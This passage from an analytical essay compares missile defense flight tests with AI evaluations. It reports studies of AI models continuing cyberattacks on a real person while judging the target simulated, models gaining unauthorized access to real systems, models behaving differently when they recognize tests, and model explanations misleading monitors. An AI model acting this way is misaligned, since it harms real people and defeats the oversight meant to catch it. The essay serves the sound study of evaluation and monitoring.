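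With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs (95 percent confidence interval, 86 to 100 percent). When the researchers added a section that ordered it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs (3 to 31 percent). The order clearly made a difference, while the facts about the maintainer did not.

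There are at least three explanations for why the facts failed to stop it:

- **Motivated reasoning.** The model may have favored whatever conclusion let it finish the task. The researchers listed 15 invalid arguments about whether the maintainer was real, and every one supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes treated the date 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although it had itself entered service in June 2026.
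- **Inattention.** Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people. A model that never considers the question will not use the answer, even if it can give that answer when asked.
- **Disbelief.** The clarifications stood in a summary that still described the attack as a work in progress, and in the replay the maintainer really was simulated. But Mythos 5 considered whether its results were simulated in only 9 percent of runs.

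Järviniemi and colleagues favor motivated reasoning as the explanation, and a further result supports this. The longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated. Another AI model judged that the new information was evidence against a simulated maintainer in 18 of 25 runs and evidence for one in only a single run. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded reasoning that helped complete tasks, whether or not it was sound, but they couldn't check this without access to Anthropic's training data. They also relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what caused its behavior.

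Other models also continued attacks that they had described as harmful. Six of the seven models in the main comparison did so when the question was whether a real person would be harmed. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the researchers found clear evidence of an inconsistency in three. The size of the inconsistency therefore depends partly on how the question is worded.

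### Why newer models attacked less

The researchers also built 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models through them several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Attempted an attack | Main reason given in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harm or scope |
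| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 sometimes prepared an attack and mostly stopped because it expected or met practical obstacles, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have gone further. Opus 5.5 instead cited harm and the limits of the task. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

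GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent may be too high as a forecast of its conduct on a real network, because in 89 percent of runs it wrote, correctly, that the results of its commands were fabricated. However, it also wrote about possible real-world harm in 99 percent of the runs in which it attacked, and the attacks violated its instructions whether or not the network was real.

Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to their lower attack rates, according to XenoSpectrum. UK AISI could not rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized the test. Both explanations may be partly right. Anthropic knows more about the training than UK AISI does, but it also has an interest in the favorable explanation.

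If all 300 of Opus 5.5's runs were informative and independent, the absence of any attack would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, an attack rate above about 1 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/300)). But suppose it recognized the test in 90 percent of runs and would never attack in those. Only the other 30 runs would then be evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognize the test, and they would rule out only rates above about 10 percent. If it recognized the test in every run, the results would give no evidence of that behavior.

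Comparing runs in which a model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't would help only a little. A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and it may mention its suspicions mainly in the most artificial scenarios, which could also differ from the rest in other ways. In tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI similarly could not rule out that recent Anthropic models had behaved differently because they recognized the evaluation.

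### Making tests harder to recognize

An obvious remedy is to make scenarios more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test setup that models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment data. A good result in such a setup is better evidence of how a model behaves in the situations it imitates. UK AISI found no sabotage by three Anthropic models in such research, but noted that a sophisticated model might act only when it was confident of success. A realistic scenario with a poor chance of success would not reveal such a model.

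Testers can also mislead themselves by revising a scenario until the model stops mentioning tests. The model may then believe the scenario is real, or it may still suspect a test without writing that down. A new model may also recognize a scenario as a test when the previous model did not. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from their main analysis of the incident because it recognized the simulation too often.

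The July exercises used the real internet, which made the online environment realistic but also allowed the models to affect real people. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests. This precaution was necessary, but testers now have to imitate much of what a model would find online, and a model can notice mistakes in the imitation.

Tests built from real use avoid some of these mistakes. A tester can give a new model a partial record of real work and see how it continues. OpenAI's September 2026 addendum on GPT-6.1 Sol, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, describes forecasting misbehavior by simulating how OpenAI's staff use Codex. OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its real internal traffic. A convincing test can therefore prompt some remarks about simulation, but they should be about as rare as they are in real work.

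Records of ordinary work contain few opportunities for serious harm, so testers have to add some, and the additions may look out of place. When a new model does something the original one did not, software has to simulate the consequences. Companies also need to protect the people whose work the records contain, which makes the records harder to share with outside testers.

### Looking inside the model and monitoring its use

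Internal probes can detect signs that a model recognizes a test even when it never says so. Testers could use them to decide which scenarios to discard, or to see whether a new model's good result coincides with a strong signal of recognition. But testers have to check a probe on new kinds of scenario, because one that has learned the style of last year's benchmarks may miss a new test. Outsiders with only API access to a model cannot use probes.

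Steering could go further by making a model act as if it were in real use. This is hard to verify because nobody knows how the model would have behaved there. Hua describes a project that trained models to act differently during evaluations. The researchers know how these models act outside evaluations, so they can check whether steering brings out that behavior. Success would be encouraging, but a deliberately trained habit may be easier to switch off than one that arose during ordinary training.

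Monitoring after release examines real events, so it avoids the problem of imitation. Anthropic has shown that it can search a very large number of records, although these came mainly from testing and training. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one case. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million, about 2 percent, that the first stage flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

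A model's explanation of its actions can also mislead a monitor. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an incident because the model's reasoning presented its actions as legitimate. A monitor that checks the model's actions without relying on its explanation should be harder to fool. Even then, reviewing old transcripts can find harm only after it has happened.

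### If behavior is good in both settings

One objection is that awareness of tests is harmless if a model behaves well both in tests and in real use. People often behave better when they think someone is watching, and Anthropic's researchers viewed Sonnet 4.5's behavior similarly, according to Transformer. Speaking up can also be safer. According to the Sonnet 4.5 system card, quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, a model should voice doubts about an outlandish scenario rather than "play along with potentially harmful actions."

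Recognizing tests might even improve a model's behavior in real use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90 percent of tests and in 10 percent of real conversations. If only one conversation in 1,000 is a test, more than 99 percent of its suspicions will be mistaken. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would therefore behave well in a tenth of its real conversations, though it could still behave differently in the rest.

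The objection is correct if its condition holds, but a test that the model recognizes cannot show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. The steering results for Sonnet 4.5 are some evidence that the condition did not fully hold for that model. Mythos 5 presents a different problem, because it attacked a real maintainer while believing that the maintainer was part of an exercise. Test awareness can be harmful when a model mistakes real people or systems for part of the test.

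To look for evidence that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, researchers could run matched pairs of scenarios with the same task and temptation but different clues about testing. They would first need to confirm that the clues changed what the model believed. If misconduct occurred in 1 percent of recognized tests and 2 percent of unrecognized ones, they would need about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If behavior is the same, raising or lowering the model's internal signals for testing should also leave the rate of misconduct unchanged across several models and steering methods.

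They would then have to compare the test results with real use, counting only situations where the model had a similar opportunity to misbehave. Ruling out a misconduct rate above 1 percent takes about 300 such opportunities with no misconduct. If one real task in 10,000 offers such an opportunity, a developer would have to monitor about three million tasks. The monitor would also have to reliably recognize misconduct when the model describes it as part of the job.

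## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

No published work appears to compare GMD's flight tests with AI evaluations. The closest is probably a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, which revives arguments the computer scientist David Parnas made in 1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* explains that Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defense plan because he did not believe anyone could make the plan's software trustworthy. The column adds that a defense built on assumptions about particular attacks and decoys will probably fail, because the assumptions will be incomplete.

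The table compares one established case from each field for each kind of favorable condition.

| Condition | Interception tests | AI evaluations | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance knowledge | Engineers loaded the predicted appearance of each object into the kill vehicle. | Three models could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions. | Good |
| An easy target | The only balloon in the first three attempts was about six times as bright as the warhead. | Benchmarks that reuse AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, contain numbers that suit easy arithmetic. | Weak: the exam's authors were not trying to help a model. |
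| Added aids | A beacon on the warhead helped the program aim the interceptor. | OpenAI's researchers gave gpt-oss hints in some hacking tests. | Weak: OpenAI wanted a low score, so the hints worked against it. |
| Chosen procedure | Planners timed the successful flights so that the Sun lit the target. | Grok 3 scored 84.6 percent on a science test with several attempts per question and 80.2 percent with one. | Good |
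| Selective reporting | The Missile Defense Agency counts a glancing blow in 2006 as a success. | Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4 and advertised the score of a version that customers could not get. | Partial: the agency disclosed the glancing blow, but Meta did not have to publish its other variants' scores. |

Advance knowledge is the closest match between missile defense tests and AI evaluations, although an AI model can also find the answers for itself. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When the company blocked their access to Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent.

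The 2006 flight matches selective reporting better than the table suggests. According to *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008), the agency had advertised it beforehand as a sensor test, not an interception attempt. A miss would then have been easy to leave out of the record. Suppose a program runs ten flights, each with a 50 percent chance of a hit, and announces five of them as sensor tests but counts those as interception attempts if they hit. On average it will report five hits in 7.5 attempts, a success rate of 67 percent. A developer that decides which benchmarks to publish after seeing the scores gains in the same way.

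Favorable conditions do not guarantee success in either field. Coyle said the GMD flight tests were "scripted for success" and that he was astonished so many had failed (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Senior Science Fellow Philip Coyle Quoted in the Associated Press*, 2017).

### Differences in cost, incentives and exposure

In one study, UK AISI ran single models through 500 simulated hacking exercises. Five hundred GMD flight tests would cost at least $100 billion, at $200 million or more each, and would take 625 years at the program's pace of 20 attempts in 25 years. An AI developer therefore has much less excuse for a small sample, at least when software can run and grade the test. But cost does not fully explain GMD's small sample. Spinardi notes that the interceptors of Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s, had 165 flight tests, even though they carried nuclear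 warheads and so did not have to hit their targets directly.

Cheap AI trials can lead a model to suspect that it is being tested, a drawback that missile flights don't have. *If this were a test how much would it cost*, a forum post, points out that a model can estimate the cost of staging its situation. If a user claims to have seized a country's nuclear arsenal and asks whether to threaten the world with it, the model has good reason to suspect a test, because an evaluator could have typed the question in a minute. If evaluators stage a situation T times and it really happens R times, a model that can't otherwise tell the difference should put the probability of a test at T/(T + R). For something that really happens once, ten trials make that probability 91 percent and 10,000 trials make it 99.99 percent. The most convincing tests may need expert staff and elaborate simulations, which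 are expensive.

The difference in incentives changes what an easy test can prove. A missile defense sponsor wants a hit, but learns little about harder targets when a kill vehicle hits a warhead next to one bright balloon. An AI developer wants its model to fail tests of dangerous abilities, and failure on an easy test is informative because a model that cannot answer basic questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) attributes a similar argument to the researcher Luca Righetti, that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous.

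Righetti's argument depends on how hard the testers tried, because a model's test results might not reveal what it can do, as *Safety Cases* (2024) points out. Hints and extra tools therefore make a low danger score more credible, whereas the beacon made a hit less credible as evidence about a real attack.

A kill vehicle does not act differently because someone is testing it. The nearest equivalent in missile defense is hardware that receives special treatment before a flight, such as the screened batteries in the 2014 test. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer analogy to AI, because their software detected emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only then. But Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, whereas a language model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that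 evaluators should use game theory to work out how a model that understands its situation would respond to a test.

Security researchers have long faced a similar problem with malicious software that behaves harmlessly when it detects an analyst's sandbox. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and Sahin, 2026) draws on that experience to recommend running an AI agent in several versions of the test software and reporting the worst result, treating any attempt to probe the environment as a warning sign, and repeating tests unpredictably after release. Reporting the worst result would suit both fields, but missile testers have little use for the other two measures.

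People also start using AI models as soon as developers release them, so many faults show up quickly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a report that attackers inserted malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organizations in 2025, which no test before release could have recorded. GMD has never faced an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* argues that only combat can prove a missile defense, and cites a software fault that forced F-22 fighters to follow tanker planes back to Hawaii. Engineers fixed the fault within 48 hours, but a missile defense has to work within minutes.

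Ordinary use provides much less evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose a billion conversations include only 30 serious attempts to build a weapon with a model's help. If all 30 attempts are independent and fail, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the success rate is still about 10 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/30)). The other conversations add almost nothing to that estimate. To assess the risk of catastrophic misuse, AI developers therefore depend on artificial tests nearly as much as the Missile Defense Agency does.

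### Borrowing from weapons testing and other industries

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, considers how much of the service's 75 years of test practice applies to AI. The committee found that the same basic engineering principles apply but that the usual procedures fail. An aircraft normally passes developmental tests, then operational tests, and then enters service. But developers keep retraining an AI system, its output can vary from run to run, and it will meet conditions that its training data did not include.

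The committee cited missile defense as a good example. An official from the Pentagon's operational test office told it that several Missile Defense Agency projects had produced high-performing systems, largely because users, developers and testers worked together early and often. The National Academies also noted that the agency used simulation extensively alongside real hardware. But the test office later judged the agency's simulations inadequate for operational assessments, so the example is better evidence for early cooperation than for relying on simulation.

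Researchers disagree about how much AI changes testing. According to *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024), the goals and needs of testing are not fundamentally different for AI, and many of AI's problems already exist in older systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) examines 240 test practices, identifies eight assumptions behind them and describes how AI agents violate each one. Both positions are reasonable, because testers may need new methods to pursue the same goal of realistic evidence.

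Medicine and aviation offer models of independent review and mandatory incident reporting. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls these analogies useful but imperfect, partly because AI changes quickly and partly because people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure. On the second point, missile defense is closer to medicine. Despite the dispute over the 2006 flight, everyone agrees that an interceptor is meant to destroy the warhead, whereas AI researchers still argue about what counts as "reasoning."

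Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to how AI companies have borrowed from safety engineering. In engineering, a safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a defined environment. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies apply the term to general-purpose models without specifying the use or a numerical limit on risk. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet established defense standards. They also reject comparisons between AI and the nuclear arms race, partly because AI is not itself a weapon.

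They are right to demand a defined use, and the same demand applies to DOT&E's finding on GMD, which doesn't define "small number" or "simple countermeasures". But standards don't help when a program is exempt from them, and in 2002 Rumsfeld exempted missile defense from many of the Pentagon's. Their description of dangerous AI capabilities as speculative is out of date, because models have since gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests.

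### What connects a test to a claim about use

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the idea to AI benchmarks by separating the ability being measured, the task used to test it, the scoring rule and the claim based on the results. For GMD, the ability is stopping a missile attack, the task is hitting a mock warhead, the scoring rule defines a hit, and the claim is that the system can defend the country. The bright balloon is a weakness in the task, and the dispute over the glancing blow is about the scoring rule.

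Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to accompanied 53.4 percent of them. The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it is better evidence about academic practice than about the benchmark results companies publish when they launch models. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was only moderate.

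One of their examples is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They considered the score a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, but less clearly a valid measure of logical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a further check, which is whether scores on several benchmarks for one ability agree with each other and form a pattern that distinguishes that ability from others. This check is practical for AI because trials are cheap, but GMD has too few flights for anything similar.

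A safety case has to connect the test to the harm people want to prevent. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) does this for cyberattacks in three steps. The developer describes an attacker, a method and a target, chooses a task that represents part of that attack, and tests the model on it. If the task is a poor substitute for the attack, even a perfectly run test cannot support the conclusion.

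In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that a model would need both exceptional stealth and an understanding of its own situation to do this, and that test results showed Gemini fell short. The reviewers judged the evidence in three respects that also apply to missile tests.

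| What has to hold | For an interception test | For a test of a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| The task represents the ability. | The decoys resemble those an attacker would use. | The tasks require the same skills as causing the harm. |
| The result is reliable. | The program has flown often enough to estimate a success rate. | The model fails consistently, even when testers try hard to make it succeed. |
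| The result carries over to real use. | The kill vehicle would do as well against a tumbling warhead or at night. | The model would still fail with the tools and information it has at work. |

Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a trading error cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Both were accidents, so they show that a single bad change can do great damage, but not how easily a saboteur could get one approved.

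For each piece of evidence, the reviewers asked whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. In mathematical terms,

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if it is false).

A kill vehicle that can recognize a disguised warhead and one that cannot would be about equally likely to score a hit in a test where the only decoy is one bright balloon. The ratio of those two probabilities is close to 1, so a hit barely changes the odds that the kill vehicle can recognize a disguised warhead.

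A test that an AI model recognizes has the same weakness. Suppose a safe model never misbehaves, while an unsafe one misbehaves in 20 percent of the runs it doesn't recognize as tests and in none of the runs it does. If the model could not recognize any of the runs, ten clean ones would multiply the odds that it is safe by about 9 (1/0.8¹⁰). If an unsafe model would recognize nine runs in ten, it would misbehave in 2 percent of all runs, and ten clean runs would multiply the odds by only about 1.2 (1/0.98¹⁰). These figures are illustrative. Barrett and colleagues declined to publish such numbers because they considered the probabilities too subjective.

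### Publishing the conditions with the results

The missile record suggests that sponsors should publish test conditions along with results. Henry Obering, a former director of the Missile Defense Agency, rejected a critic's charge that the agency rigged its tests by telling crews the target's exact timing and path, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Obering knew the classified details, but outsiders could not check his answer. DOT&E later found that three of four GMD tests from 2010 to 2014 had limited advance information, which suggests the charge was too broad, at least for those later flights.

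Publication can also do harm. An enemy could learn which decoys the defense has never faced, and an AI model could learn a test from a description in its training data. Barrett and colleagues add that public criticism may discourage companies from publishing safety cases. They propose that a company disclose the existence of confidential evidence, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers.

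This compromise works well for AI, because a developer can publish the number of attempts, the amount of computation used and the scoring rule without publishing the questions. It works less well for missile defense, where even a general description of the decoys may help an enemy. In both fields, sponsors could at least announce before a test what will count as success.

### Separating demonstrations from assessments

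The purpose of a demonstration is to show that something can work, while the purpose of an assessment is to find out how well it works and where it fails. Spinardi argues that GMD flights had to serve both purposes. Engineers needed to learn from them, but Congress and the public treated them as proof that the system worked. In 2001 Kadish said that a program that never failed was not pushing hard enough. In 2005, after three failures, a review team advised that successful tests would send "a strong message to adversaries," and in 2006 another general at the agency described its approach as "Test to verify, not to discover."

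Spinardi concludes that early deployment made the agency afraid of failure and led it to design easier tests. The absence of decoys after 2002 supports this. But the later tests also used new flight paths and interceptors like those in service, and simplifying a test after several failures can be good engineering. Similarly, a score published at an AI model's launch may be used both to advertise the model and to decide whether to rely on it.

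The main objection is that AI development has no clear point at which demonstration ends and assessment begins, and the National Academies committee found no such boundary between developmental and operational testing of AI. The Department of Defense (2025) recommends involving test teams from the start, and GAO has called for repeated testing with ongoing advice from users. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* suggests that evidence from developmental tests should count toward operational findings, which could save time and reduce the need for expensive trials.

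These proposals fit the lesson if testers separate tests by purpose instead of by date. A developer can run both kinds of test throughout development, as long as it decides in advance which runs will support a claim about real use and keeps the questions in those runs out of training. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends a gradual transition of this kind, with operational tests only for models that have appeared reliable and controllable enough in developmental tests.

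### Who designs the hard cases

Sessler and colleagues proposed in 2000 that an independent team should design countermeasures for missile defense tests. People who design AI tests should likewise have no stake in the result, whether the developer wants a high score or a low one. To counter the confirmation bias of the people who had written the safety case, Barrett and colleagues tried to show that DeepMind's system was unsafe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also recommends that independent auditors make adversarial tests a core part of their work on misuse and security, and warns against criteria that turn into box-ticking.

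But the people who know a system best usually work for its developer. Outsiders may design cases that are difficult but irrelevant, and cannot cover every case. Some attacks on AI depend on a hidden trigger, and the National Academies committee considered it impractical to test every possible trigger. A missile defense program has the same problem with decoys, although the laws of physics at least limit what an attacker can build.

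Evaluators also need more than a separate employer to be independent. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies methods from military wargames to AI evaluation, describes a medical question that eight AI systems got wrong. An AI model that checked the answer key agreed with the eight systems rather than with the original source. This is a single case, but it shows that evaluators and the systems they test can make the same mistake. The 1998 review of TRW's software had a related weakness, because the reviewers started from data that the contractors had already processed. Outside test designers therefore need access to the system and to raw data. The developer's engineers should still be able to point out unrealistic cases, but they should not make the final decision.

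### The power to reject a test plan

AI has no publicly known equivalent of DOT&E's power to reject a test plan. According to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), independent scrutiny in established industries generally increases with the potential for harm. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* traces the Pentagon's need for an independent test office to Colonel James Burton's fight with officials who rigged tests of the Bradley armored vehicle.

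DOT&E's history also raises the objection that a government can weaken an independent office it has created. War on the Rocks (2025), a defense website, put that year's cut in the office's resources at 80 percent. Even at full strength, the office could not make GMD tests realistic while the program was exempt from the usual rules. The power to reject plans is worth little unless the law also prevents the sponsor from going ahead without approval.

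Delay may be a greater problem for AI than for missile defense. Six reviewers, each working about one day a week, took three months to complete one round of comments on DeepMind's safety case. If every new model had to wait that long, the developer might finish the next model before the review ended. But an outside body could approve a test plan while the developer is still training the model, and it could do this only for models that might cause severe harm.

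Industry could also create an outside body without a new law. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products for companies that choose to pay for certification. Voluntary certification works when customers avoid uncertified products, so it might help a hospital or bank choose an AI model. It would do less to prevent catastrophic misuse, because most potential victims are not the developer's customers.
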